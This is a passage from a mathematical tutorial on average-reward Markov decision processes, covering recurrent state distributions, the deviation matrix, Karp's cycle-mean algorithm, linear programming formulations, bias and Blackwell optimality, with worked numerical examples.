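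An expected value can leave out even more when the policy changes over time. Neyman describes a strategy whose average reward keeps swinging, like the share of time in the earlier example of an agent that switches between X and Y. A random event with probability 1/2 near the beginning decides which stretches of time give a reward of 1 per step and which give 0. The expected reward is therefore 1/2 at every step, although the average never settles in any run. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, the average settles in each run, but different runs may settle at different numbers, as they do after a gamble.

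### Why averages are needed

It might seem simpler to define the long-run share of a state as the limit of the probability that the agent is there at step t. For the unreliable loop this works. If the agent starts in A, the probability that it is in A after t steps is

7/11 + (4/11) × (-0.1)ᵗ,

which is 1, then 0.6, 0.64 and 0.636, and so on towards 7/11.

For the reliable loop, the state probabilities don't converge. Under "go", the probability of being in A is 1 at every even step and 0 at every odd step, because the agent can return to A only after an even number of steps. The *period* of a recurrent class is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the agent can return to a state, and it is the same for every state in the class. The A–B loop has period 2. If the period is 1, the class is *aperiodic* and the probabilities converge. A class is aperiodic if the agent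 has any chance of staying put in at least one of its states, since it can then return to that state in one step.

Averages over time converge in both cases. Under "go", the average probability of being in A over the first T steps approaches 1/2 as T grows. In *Advanced Finite Regular Markov Chains*, notes on Puterman's theory, Nazarathy (2014) defines the long-run probabilities as limits of such averages and points out that they equal the plain limits only when those exist. Nazarathy then assumes a single aperiodic class for simplicity. Schweitzer states that the averages converge for every policy that stays the same over time, including policies that choose at random.

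Discounting also averages over time, but with weights (1 - γ)γᵗ instead of equal weights over the first T steps. The two methods give the same limit, as the following expansion shows.

### The expansion of the visit counts

We can collect the recurrent state distributions from every starting state into one table, P∗, in which row s is the distribution from s. By definition, it is the limit of (1 - γ)(I - γP)⁻¹. It satisfies

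P∗P = PP∗ = P∗P∗ = P∗,

which means that taking one more step, before or after the long run, makes no difference.

Now split each table of t-step probabilities into its long-run part and the rest:

Pᵗ = P∗ + (Pᵗ - P∗).

The discounted sum of the first part is exactly P∗/(1 - γ). For the second part, the identities above give Pᵗ - P∗ = (P - P∗)ᵗ when t is at least 1. The sum is therefore another geometric series, with one correction for step 0:

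Σₜ γᵗ(Pᵗ - P∗) = (I - γ(P - P∗))⁻¹ - P∗.

Nothing goes wrong here at γ = 1, because I - P + P∗ has an inverse. To check this, suppose that x = (P - P∗)x for some list of numbers x. Multiplying both sides by P∗ gives P∗x = 0, so x = Px. Repeating the step gives x = Pᵗx for every t, and hence x = P∗x = 0. Only the zero list satisfies the equation, which is the condition for an inverse to exist. As γ approaches one, the second part therefore approaches

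H = (I - P + P∗)⁻¹ - P∗,

the *deviation matrix*, and altogether

(I - γP)⁻¹ = P∗/(1 - γ) + H + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches one.

The expansion goes back to Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits the short version to him and also gives a full version that writes the remainder as a series in powers of (1 - γ)/γ. So as γ approaches one, the remainder shrinks at least in proportion to 1 - γ.

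The first term of the expansion is the number of visits the agent would make if it visited each state at its long-run rate from step 0, and it grows without limit as γ approaches one. The entries of H correct for how the agent actually begins, and they stay the same size. The entries for "go" from the start are as follows.

| State | Long-run share | Entry of H | First two terms at γ = 0.9 | Actual visits at γ = 0.9 |
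|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A | 1/2 | -0.75 | 4.25 | 4.26 |
| B | 1/2 | -1.25 | 3.75 | 3.84 |

The agent visits the start and c once each, so their entries are both 1. It reaches the loop two steps late, so A and B each lose one visit, half a visit for each step. A also gains a quarter of a visit and B loses another quarter because the agent enters the loop at A. The four entries sum to zero, as in every row of H, because the agent is always in exactly one state, so an extra visit to one state means one fewer visit to another.

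H needs averaging too, which is where the quarter comes from. If the agent starts in A, its visits to A differ from the long-run rate by +1/2, then -1/2, then +1/2, and so on. The running total of these differences alternates between 1/2 and 0 and never settles, but its average is 1/4. In Nazarathy's aperiodic case, the differences shrink to zero and H is the sum of Pᵗ - P∗ over all t.

Multiplying H by the rewards gives a policy's *bias*, which can distinguish policies that have the same average reward. The bias of "go" is -5.5, so its value at γ = 0.99 should be about 100 - 5.5 = 94.5, as in the earlier table.

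The same algebra shows that plain averaging and discounting give the same limit. The sum of the first T powers of P, starting from I, equals T × P∗ plus a table whose entries stay bounded as T grows, so dividing the sum by T gives P∗ in the limit. We can therefore read a recurrent state distribution as the share of time spent in each state, even though it is defined by discounted visits.

### What a state inherits from the states it can reach

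In a deterministic environment, an agent that can reach a state can also have any long-run future available from that state. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves this and shows how it fails when there is chance.

Suppose the agent can get from s to s′, and some policy produces a path from s′ onwards. From s, the agent can take a shortest route to any state on that path and then follow the path. A policy fixes one action per state, but the route and the path never require different actions in the same state, because a shortest route meets the path only at the route's last state. The agent ends up on the same cycle as before, so every recurrent state distribution available from s′ is also available from s.

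Turner's counterexample with chance has four states. From state 2, one action leads to state 3 or state 4 with a probability of one half each. An agent in state 3 can choose a recurrent state distribution with all its weight on state 3 or all on state 4. An agent in state 1 can choose between half on each of those states and all on state 4. It can reach state 3 but can't have all its weight there, because it gets there only half of the time.

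Turner adds that inheritance can fail even when the agent reaches s′ with probability one. The agent might need to act one way in a state to reach s′ and another way in the same state afterwards, which a fixed policy can't do. This can happen with only three states, U, V and W. In U, the agent can stay or move to V. From V, every action leads to U or to the terminal state W, each with probability one half. The table gives the recurrent state distributions for each choice in U.

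| Starting state | If the policy stays in U | If the policy moves from U to V |
|---|---|---|
| U | all on U | all on W |
| V | half on U, half on W | all on W |

An agent in U can reach V in one step with certainty, but it can't get the even split available from V. To get that split, the agent would have to move the first time it was in U and stay the second time.

Lacking this option does not lower the agent's best average reward. If the reward in U is 1 and the reward in W is 0, the best average reward is one half from V and 1 from U. If the rewards are swapped, it is 1 from both. Turner proves, in a lemma for all finite environments, that if some policy takes the agent from s to s′ with probability one, then the best average reward from s is at least as high as from s′, whatever the rewards.

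The proof begins with an agent that can remember its history. It goes to s′ and then switches to the best policy from there, and the journey doesn't affect its long-run average reward. This behaviour may not be a fixed policy, as the case of U shows. But for any discount factor below one, some fixed policy does at least as well as any behaviour that uses memory. Since there are finitely many fixed policies, at least one does so at discount factors arbitrarily close to one. Its average reward is therefore at least as high as that of the agent with memory, though its state distribution may be different.

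The lemma requires the agent to reach s′ with probability one. In the three-choice example, the average reward in D is 1.2, but an agent at the start can reach D with probability at most 3/4. Its best average reward is only 1, which it gets by choosing "go".

Turner calls an environment *communicating* if the agent can get from every state to every other with positive probability. For any target state, some policy then reaches it with probability one. In each state, this policy chooses an action that has some chance of bringing the agent a step closer to the target. From any state, the agent has at least some fixed positive chance of arriving within N steps, and if it doesn't arrive, it can try again from wherever it is. The probability that it never arrives is zero, for the same reason that its time in transient states is limited.

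In a communicating environment, the lemma therefore applies in both directions between any two states, so the best average reward is the same from every state. The sets of available distributions can still differ between states. If W in the example were not terminal, and the agent could stay there or go back to V, the environment would be communicating, but the even split between U and W would still be available from V and not from U. This distribution is *dominated*, meaning that no reward function makes it the unique best choice. In a communicating environment, the sets can differ only in dominated distributions.

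An agent in a communicating environment can make any mistake early on and still get the best long-run average. An environment with a terminal state and at least one other state is never communicating. In the three-choice example, the best average reward is 1 from the start, 1.2 from D and 0 from O, so an agent that lands in O can no longer get the average of 1 that was available at the start.

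## Maximising average reward as a choice among recurrent state distributions

The *average reward* of a policy from a given start is the reward per step that the agent can expect in the long run. To calculate it, add up the expected rewards of the first T steps, divide by T, and let T grow:

average reward = lim (1/T) × (E[r(s₀)] + E[r(s₁)] + … + E[r(s_T₋₁)]).

According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Ronald Howard studied average reward in 1960 because the undiscounted total reward can be infinite. Many authors follow him in calling the average reward the *gain*.

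We can group this sum by state, as we did with the discounted value. The average over the first T steps is then the sum over states of r(s) times the average probability of being in s during those steps. For a fixed policy, these average probabilities converge to the recurrent state distribution d, so

average reward = Σₛ d(s) r(s).

A policy's normalised value approaches its average reward as γ approaches one. If the reward also depends on the action, Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, first average each state's reward over the actions the policy takes there.

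From a given start, an agent that maximises average reward therefore chooses, from a finite list of distributions, the one with the largest dot product with the rewards. In the three-choice example, the list has three distributions.

| Choice | Recurrent state distribution | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| stop | all on O | 0 |
| go | 1/2 on A, 1/2 on B | 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1 |
| gamble | 1/4 on O, 3/4 on D | 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.2 = 0.9 |

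"Go" is best, and it remains best until the reward at D exceeds 4/3.

Turner and colleagues call a policy *average-optimal* if its recurrent state distribution has the highest average reward from every starting state. Such a policy always exists in a finite environment, because some fixed policy is best from every state at discount factors arbitrarily close to one, and that policy also has the highest average reward from every state. In the three-choice example, the average-optimal policies are those that choose "go" at the start. The actions in the other five states make no difference, so 243 of the 729 policies are average-optimal. If two distributions tie for the highest average reward, policies that lead to either of them are average-optimal.

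### Dominated distributions are not corners

To see which distributions on the list are dominated, we can treat each one as a point with one coordinate per state. The *convex hull* of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points that aren't on one line, it is a triangle and its interior. A distribution is the unique best choice for some reward function exactly when it is a corner of the convex hull, meaning it isn't a weighted average of the other points.

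If a state distribution is a weighted average of others, its average reward is the same weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than all of them. If it is not a weighted average of the others, a hyperplane separates it from their convex hull. The vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing towards the distribution, has one entry per state. With those entries as rewards, the distribution has a higher average reward than all the others.

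An agent that can stay in A, stay in B or alternate between them has three distributions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), where the first number is the share of time in A. The last point is halfway between the other two. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 0, staying in A gives an average reward of 2 and alternating gives 1. Alternating is dominated because it can match staying in the better state when the rewards are equal, but never do better.

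If the agent can stay in A but has to leave B after one step, the list contains only (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Both points are now corners, because they are the ends of a line segment. Alternating is strictly best whenever B has a higher reward than A. With rewards of 0 in A and 2 in B, staying in A gives an average of 0 and alternating gives 1, which is the best possible because the agent can be in B at most every other step.

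Turner and colleagues' running example has one pair of states of each kind. Six distributions are available from its starting state. Only the one produced by alternating between the two states where the agent can stay is dominated, so five are non-dominated.

The number of corners can be much smaller than the number of distributions. In the four-state environment where the agent can move anywhere or stay put, there are 15 recurrent state distributions. The four that stay in a single state are the corners of a tetrahedron. The six that split their time between two states are the midpoints of its edges, the four that visit three states are the centres of its faces, and the one that visits all four states is the tetrahedron's centre. For N states connected in this way, there are 2ᴺ - 1 distributions and N corners. If the agent can never stay put, 11 of the 15 distributions remain and the six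 midpoints become the corners.

Adding an option can make a corner into a dominated point. In the three-choice example, "gamble" is a corner because no other choice leads to D. If the agent could also move directly to D with certainty, "gamble" would be a weighted average of "stop" and the new choice, so it could never be the only best choice.

An agent can ignore dominated distributions without losing any average reward. If a dominated distribution is optimal for some reward function, then every corner with positive weight in the average that forms it must also be optimal, because if one were worse, another would have to be better. At least two corners therefore tie with it. Turner proves the corresponding result for visit distributions at any discount factor between zero and one.

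This applies only to objectives that add up rewards. Someone who wants an agent to divide its time evenly between A and B can't express that with a reward for each state if the agent can stay in either one. The best they can do is make the agent indifferent to how it divides its time.

### A visit distribution can be a corner when its limit is not

Each recurrent state distribution is the limit of a normalised visit distribution. A choice can be strictly best at some discount factor even though its limit is not strictly best for any rewards. Turner gives an example with four states. The agent starts in state 1 and can go to state 2, where an action leads to state 3 or state 4 with probability one half each. Going to state 2 gives a non-dominated visit distribution, but its limit, half on state 3 and half on state 4, is dominated.

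In a simple environment that fits this description, the agent in state 1 can also move directly to state 3 or state 4, and both of those are terminal. Leaving out the start, which is the same for all three choices, the values are

- via state 2: γ r₂ + (γ²/(1 - γ)) × (r₃ + r₄)/2
- straight to state 3: (γ/(1 - γ)) × r₃
- straight to state 4: (γ/(1 - γ)) × r₄

If state 2 has a reward of 1 and the other states have 0, going via state 2 has value γ and the direct moves have value 0, so going via state 2 is strictly best for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. But its normalised advantage is only γ(1 - γ), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, and all three choices have an average reward of 0.

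With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in states 2, 3 and 4, the detour is best when γ is below 2/3, and going straight to state 3 is best above that. In general, if state 3 is at least as good as state 4, the detour wins when

r₃ - r₄ < (2(1 - γ)/γ) × (r₂ - r₃).

At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is best only if the difference in reward between the terminal states is smaller than about 2 per cent of the difference between states 2 and 3. This becomes less likely as γ approaches one. If the rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that the detour is best falls to zero.

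Turner's example relies on a stochastic environment. He conjectures that in a deterministic environment the limit of a non-dominated visit distribution is always non-dominated.

A dominated visit distribution can also have a non-dominated limit. For example, suppose an agent can go to X, go to Y, or toss a coin between them, and both X and Y lead to the same terminal state. Tossing the coin gives a dominated visit distribution, because it is the average of the other two. But all three choices have the same recurrent state distribution, which is non-dominated because it is the only one.

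### Finding the best cycle

In a deterministic environment, the average reward of a policy is the mean reward of the cycle it reaches. An average-optimal policy from a given start therefore leads to the reachable cycle with the highest mean. Finding the cycle with the lowest mean is the same problem with the signs of the rewards reversed, and *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) describes it as "basically equivalent" to solving a deterministic Markov decision process.

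Checking every cycle is feasible only in small environments. If an agent can stay put or move from any state to any other, an environment with four states has 24 cycles and one with ten has 1,112,083. Richard Karp's 1978 paper *A Characterization of the Minimum Cycle Mean in a Digraph* gives a much faster method. A digraph is a network of points joined by one-way arrows. Here the points are states and the arrows are the moves between them.

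Let n be the number of states, and let D_l(v) be the highest total reward the agent can collect on a walk of exactly l moves from the start to state v. A walk may visit the same state several times, and we count the reward of a state when the agent leaves it. If no walk of that length exists, the entry is blank. In the version for maximums, which *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) sets out, the highest mean is

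max over v of ( min over l < n of (D_n(v) - D_l(v)) / (n - l) ).

An agent starts in P and moves among three states, P, Q and R, with rewards of 2, 0 and 6. From P it can stay or move to Q, from Q it can move to P or R, and from R it must return to P. We can fill in the table of totals row by row, because the best walk with l moves to a state is the best walk with l - 1 moves to one of its predecessors, plus one more move.

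| Moves | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The last entry under P is 8, the largest of 4 + 2 (arriving from P), 4 + 0 (from Q) and 2 + 6 (from R). The quotients for P are (8 - 0)/3 ≈ 2.67, (8 - 2)/2 = 3 and (8 - 4)/1 = 4, so the smallest is 8/3. The smallest quotient is 2 for both Q and R. The largest of these three minimums is 8/3, the mean reward of the cycle from P to Q to R and back to P. Staying in P has a mean reward of 2, and alternating between P and Q has a mean reward of 1.

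Subtracting the highest mean from every reward lowers each quotient by that mean, so to prove the formula we only need to show that it gives zero when the highest mean is zero. In that case no cycle has a positive total. Cutting a cycle out of a walk therefore never lowers the walk's total, so for each state one of the best walks has fewer than n moves. Some D_l(v) with l below n is then at least as large as D_n(v), so the smallest quotient for every state is zero or less.

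We still need a state whose smallest quotient is exactly zero. Let w be a state on a reachable cycle with a total of zero. Take a best walk to w that has fewer than n moves, and continue round the cycle until the walk has n moves and ends at some state v. No other walk to v can have a higher total, because the agent could then follow that walk and complete the cycle from v to w, which would beat the best walk to w. So D_n(v) is at least as large as every D_l(v), and none of the quotients for v is negative.

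The formula gives only the highest mean, but we can find a cycle that attains it by tracing back the walk of n moves to the state v that gave the maximum. This walk makes n moves among n states, so it contains a cycle. After the same subtraction, cutting out this cycle leaves a shorter walk to v, whose total can't exceed D_n(v), so the cycle's total isn't negative. No cycle has a positive total, so this one has the highest mean. In the example, the walk is P, Q, R, P, which is itself the best cycle. According to *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026), Karp's own argument for this step was incorrect, and nobody noticed for four decades.

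The method examines each move once for every row of the table, which in the example means 3 × 5 = 15 additions. With ten fully connected states, it needs about 1,000 steps, while checking every cycle would mean checking more than a million. *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) notes that the running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of moves on every input, so easy cases take as long as hard ones. Karp's method also finds only one best cycle when there may be several. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* proposes an extension that identifies every state on a best cycle but multiplies the running time by the number of states.

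*Policy iteration*, another common method, starts with any policy and repeatedly improves it. In the average-reward version described in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026), each round compares actions by the average reward they lead to, then uses the bias to break ties. The paper shows that for some deterministic environments, the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the environment, whereas Karp's method always finishes within a fixed multiple of the number of states times the number of moves.

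### The linear program for environments with chance

When transitions are random, instead of picking a cycle, the agent chooses how often it takes each action in each state, subject to equations that every long-run distribution must satisfy. Maximising average reward is then a *linear program*, meaning that the function being maximised and the constraints are both linear. Alan Manne proposed this approach in 1960, and Cyrus Derman developed it further in the same decade.

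Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The program is to maximise

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s)

with no x(s, a) below zero, with all of them adding up to one, and with

Σₐ x(j, a) = Σᵢ,ₐ x(i, a) P(j | i, a) for every state j,

where P(j | i, a) is the probability that action a in state i leads to j. This is the balance equation for recurrent classes, in which a state's share equals the share flowing into it, except that the agent now chooses the actions.

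An environment is *unichain* if every policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. The long-run shares then don't depend on where the agent starts, and the program gives the best average reward. This is also true of the program in a communicating environment, where the agent can reach any recurrent class with probability one.

However, it fails in the three-choice example. No move leads to the start, so the start's share is zero, and so is the share of c. A and B must have equal shares. O and D lead only to themselves, so their equations hold for any share. The best solution puts the whole share on D, for an average reward of 1.2. That is a correct long-run distribution for an agent already in D, but an agent at the start can reach D with probability at most 3/4.

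The balance equations don't include the starting state. This makes no difference when a policy has only one recurrent class, but when there are several, the program needs a second set of variables to track how the agent enters each one.

Let β(j) be the probability that the agent starts in j, and let y(s, a) be a flow of probability that passes through s by action a before settling. The additional constraints are

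Σₐ x(j, a) + Σₐ y(j, a) = β(j) + Σᵢ,ₐ y(i, a) P(j | i, a) for every state j,

again with nothing below zero. The right-hand side is the probability that starts in j or flows into it. The left-hand side divides this probability into a part that settles in j and a part that moves on. Adding up the equations for all states gives Σ x = 1, so we no longer need that as a separate condition.

For an agent at the start of the three-choice example, write p, q and w for the flows through "stop", "go" and "gamble". They add up to one, because nothing can settle at the start. The other equations give

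- x(O) = p + w/4
- x(D) = 3w/4
- x(A) = x(B) = q/2

The average reward is 2 × q/2 + 1.2 × 3w/4 = q + 0.9w. Its maximum is 1, at q = 1, where the agent chooses "go". The share of D can no longer exceed 3/4.

The flows are closely related to the deviation matrix H from the expansion of the visit counts. If we take the entries of H for "go" from the start and add 1.25 to those for A and B, we get 1 for the start, 1 for c, 0.5 for A and 0 for B. These values satisfy the flow equations. The addition doesn't affect the equations because it is a multiple of the loop's stationary distribution, so it adds as much flow into each state as out of it. The flows therefore contain the information about the early steps that the long-run shares leave out.

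Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg showed in the late 1970s how to get an optimal policy from a solution at a corner of the feasible set. In a state with a positive share, the agent takes an action whose x is positive. In any other state, it takes an action whose y is positive. If β gives every state positive probability, the policy is average-optimal from every starting state.

The linear program is small compared with the list of policies. An environment with 100 states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but its program has 600 variables and 200 equations. The *simplex method*, a standard way of solving linear programs, moves from corner to corner, improving the objective. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) proves that in deterministic environments with discounting, the number of moves is at most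 a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

In a finite environment, an agent cannot increase the highest average reward it can achieve by choosing at random, changing its behaviour over time or taking its whole history into account.

For a deterministic environment, we can show this by cutting out cycles. Take any sequence of T moves, however the agent chose them. Whenever the agent returns to a state it has visited before, cut out the cycle it has just completed. At the end, only a path with at most n - 1 moves is left. Every cycle has a mean reward no higher than λ, the highest mean available. The average over the T moves therefore exceeds λ by at most

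(n - 1)(R - λ)/T,

where R is the highest reward in any state. In the example with P, Q and R, this is less than 0.007 after 1,000 moves. A fixed policy that goes to the best cycle has an average reward of λ, so no other behaviour does better in the long run.

With chance, the agent can't choose which cycles it completes, but a similar argument works. Let g(s) be the best average reward of any fixed policy from s. In every finite environment, there are numbers h(s) such that for every state s and action a,

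r(s) + Σⱼ P(j | s, a) h(j) ≤ g(s) + h(s).

If we add up these inequalities over the first T steps, every h cancels except those at the first and last steps. No action can raise the expected value of g, because a fixed policy that took it would then do better than the best fixed policy. So whatever the agent does, its expected total reward over T steps is at most T × g(start) plus a constant.

For the three-choice example, these numbers satisfy the inequalities.

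| | start | c | A | B | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| h | -5 | -4 | 1 | 0 | -4 | -4 |

For "gamble", for instance, the left side is 0 + 1/4 × (-4) + 3/4 × (-4) = -4, and the right side is 1 - 5 = -4. On the states that "go" visits, h is the policy's bias plus 0.5. However it acts, an agent at the start can expect a total reward of at most T over T steps.

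Random or changing behaviour can produce long-run distributions that no fixed policy has. Suppose an agent can stay in A or in B, but leaves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2 at each step. It then spends two thirds of its time in A. This distribution is on the line between the distributions for staying in A and staying in B, so its average reward is between theirs. Derman proved that the long-run distributions of all behaviours, including those with memory, lie in the convex hull of the distributions of the fixed policies. Average reward is linear in the distribution, so some corner of the hull maximises it, and each corner is the distribution of a fixed policy.

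All of this assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Suppose two rooms on either side of a corridor look the same to an agent without memory, and it has to go right to leave one and left to leave the other. If it always goes right, it gets stuck in one of the rooms, but if it tosses a coin each time, it eventually gets out. Montúfar and Rauh show that when at most k states could have produced an observation, the agent needs to randomise among at most k actions after it, so a single action is enough if the agent can identify its state. For average reward, they assume that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other and that the process is aperiodic.

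Without that assumption, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can't tell three states apart, starts in the first, and gets a reward of 1 in the second and 0 in the others. "Stay" keeps it in place in the first two states, and "go" moves it from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Both actions move it from the third back to the second. If the agent chooses "go" with probability p > 0 at each step, its average reward is 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. But at p = 0 it never leaves the first state, so its average reward is 0.

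## Average-optimal policies and policies optimal near a discount factor of one

Two policies with the same average reward are equally good in the limit as the discount factor approaches one, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 may still strictly prefer one of them. *Blackwell optimality* is a stricter criterion than average optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some discount factor below one, it is optimal from every starting state at that discount factor and at every higher one below one.

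### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

The best policy can change as γ rises. In the three-choice example, the best policy is to gamble at γ = 0.9 and to go at γ = 0.99. Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a finite environment the best policy can't keep changing forever as γ approaches one. If it did, no policy would be Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise a version of the proof from Puterman's textbook.

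Since a policy's visit counts are ratios of polynomials in γ, its value, which is the sum of those counts times the rewards, is also a ratio of polynomials. The same is true of the difference between the values of two policies from the same state. This difference can be zero only where its numerator is zero, and a polynomial has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. So from that state, the two policies have equal values either at every discount factor or at only finitely many.

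We consider every pair of policies and every starting state, leaving out cases where the two values are equal at every discount factor. For each remaining case, we record the largest discount factor below one at which the two values are equal, or 0 if there is none. There are finitely many policies and states, so this list is finite and its largest number, which we call γ̄, is below one.

If a policy is optimal at some discount factor above γ̄, its value there is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. The difference between two policies' values from the same state can't change sign without passing through zero, and above γ̄ it is either always zero or never zero. The policy therefore remains optimal at every higher discount factor below one, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

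For the three-choice example, the value of "go" minus the value of "gamble" is

γ(4γ² + 1.1γ - 4.9)/(1 - γ²).

The bracket has one zero between 0 and 1, at about 0.978. "Go" is better than "stop" at discount factors above about 0.78, so it is the best choice at every discount factor between about 0.978 and 1.

The number of changes is finite, but it can be large. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an agent that chooses between an immediate reward of 1, with nothing afterward, and a fixed sequence of N rewards. The value of the sequence is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are those rewards. For any odd N, a designer can choose the rewards so that the polynomial crosses 1, and the best choice switches, at any N - 1 discount factors.

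The proof fails if the values aren't ratios of polynomials. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and a policy's value is its value under the worst probabilities in that set. If the set has finitely many corners, a similar argument works because each corner gives a ratio of polynomials. For a set with infinitely many corners, *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a counterexample with two actions whose values cross infinitely often as γ approaches one, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal, even if it uses memory. Both actions are still average-optimal.

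### Why average-optimal policies can fall short

A Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. When γ is close enough to one, its value from any state is at least as high as any other policy's, and multiplying both values by 1 - γ doesn't change this. As γ approaches one, these scaled values approach the policies' average rewards, so the Blackwell-optimal policy's average reward is also at least as high.

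An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell-optimal, because a strict advantage in discounted return can disappear when rewards are averaged over time. For example, one route to the A–B loop goes through c, with a reward of -4, and another goes through c′, with a reward of 0. Both routes give an average reward of 1, but the route through c′ is worth 4γ more, so a policy that goes through c can be average-optimal but never Blackwell-optimal. Turner's thesis gives an extreme case, an environment with a single recurrent state distribution, where every policy is average-optimal but only one of the two routes is Blackwell-optimal.

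Policies with different recurrent state distributions can also tie. If we raise D's reward in the three-choice example from 1.2 to 4/3, "gamble" has an average reward of 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as "go". "Go" still divides the agent's time equally between A and B, and "gamble" still puts 1/4 on O and 3/4 on D. The value of "go" minus the value of "gamble" is now

-4γ + 2γ²/(1 - γ²) - γ/(1 - γ) = -γ(5 + 4γ)/(1 + γ).

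| γ | Value of "go" | Value of "gamble" | Difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.93 | 9 | -4.07 | -0.407 |
| 0.99 | 94.54 | 99 | -4.46 | -0.045 |
| 0.999 | 994.50 | 999 | -4.50 | -0.0045 |
| limit | – | – | -4.5 | 0 |

"Gamble" is better than "go" at every discount factor between zero and one, and its advantage approaches 4.5 as the discount factor approaches one. The two choices have the same average reward because this advantage is divided by a total visit count that grows without limit. Of the 729 policies, the 486 that choose "go" or "gamble" at the start are average-optimal, but only the 243 that choose "gamble" are Blackwell-optimal.

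### Bias

The number -4.5 comes from the expansion of the visit counts. When γ is close to one, a policy's value is its average reward divided by 1 - γ, plus its bias, plus a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches one. If two policies have the same average reward, the first terms cancel and the difference in value approaches the difference in bias.

We can also calculate bias directly by adding up how far each expected reward is above or below the long-run average. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines bias as the limit of this sum as the number of steps grows. The expected rewards for "gamble" are 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, with a long-run average of 1. The sum is -1 after the first step and stays there, so the bias of "gamble" is -1.

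For "go", the rewards are 0, -4, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, also with an average of 1. The running sum of the differences from this average is -1, -6, -5, -6, -5 and so on, which has no limit. The definition therefore needs the same fix as the deviation matrix H, which is to average the running sums. Their average approaches -5.5, and -5.5 - (-1) = -4.5.

A higher bias helps only if the averages are equal. With D's original reward of 1.2, the bias of "gamble" is -0.9, still much higher than the -5.5 of "go". But "go" earns 0.1 more per step in the long run, which adds up to 0.1/(1 - γ) and exceeds any fixed difference once γ is close enough to one. A policy is *bias-optimal* if it is average-optimal and has the highest bias from every state among the average-optimal policies. At least one always exists in a finite environment, since every Blackwell-optimal policy is bias-optimal.

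Differences in bias don't have to come from the path to a recurrent class. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* claims that if every policy keeps returning to every state, an average-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This is not true in general, at least when rewards can depend on the action, as an example with two states, X and Y, shows. In Y, the agent receives 2 and returns to X. In X, it can cross to Y with certainty and receive nothing, or receive 1/2 and cross with probability 1/2. If it always crosses with certainty, it earns 2 at every other step, an average of 1. If it takes the 1/2, it spends two thirds of its time in X and one third in Y, and its average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. Neither policy has a transient state. But from X, the second is worth more by

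1/((1 + γ)(2 + γ))

at every discount factor, because it collects some of its reward earlier. The difference approaches 1/6.

We can compare running totals of reward instead of discounting. In the tie between "go" and "gamble", the expected total for "go" is alternately 5 and 4 behind, starting from the first step after the start. So "gamble" *overtakes* "go", meaning that from some step on its total is always at least as high. If c's reward is 1/2 instead of -4, neither choice overtakes the other, because the running total for "go" is alternately half a unit behind and half a unit ahead.

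Arthur Veinott's *average overtaking* criterion compares the averages of the running totals instead. In a finite environment, this criterion and Blackwell's method of letting the discount factor approach one both rank fixed policies with the same average reward by their bias. In *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, Jonsson (2017) notes that it was unclear what conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for either criterion to represent them, and gives two sets of axioms that characterise the two criteria for the reward sequences that fixed policies produce.

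### A sequence of finer criteria

Bias can tie as well. With a reward of 1/2 at c and 4/3 at D, "go" and "gamble" both have an average reward of 1 and a bias of -1. The value of "go" minus the value of "gamble" is

-γ(1 - γ)/(2(1 + γ)).

This difference approaches zero, but it is negative at every discount factor between zero and one, so "gamble" is again the only Blackwell-optimal choice. The running total for "go" alternates between being behind and ahead by the same amount, starting behind. With any discounting, an early shortfall counts for slightly more than a later surplus.

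In 1969, Veinott introduced a family of criteria that can settle ties of this kind. For n = -1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, a policy π* is *n-discount optimal* if, for every policy π and every starting state s,

lim (1 - γ)⁻ⁿ × (value of π* from s - value of π from s) ≥ 0

as γ approaches one. At n = -1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 - γ, so the criterion is average optimality. At n = 0, it leaves the difference as it is, which gives bias optimality. At n = 1, it divides the difference by 1 - γ and so magnifies a gap that is shrinking to zero. In the example, "go" minus "gamble" divided by 1 - γ approaches -1/4, so "go" fails at n = 1.

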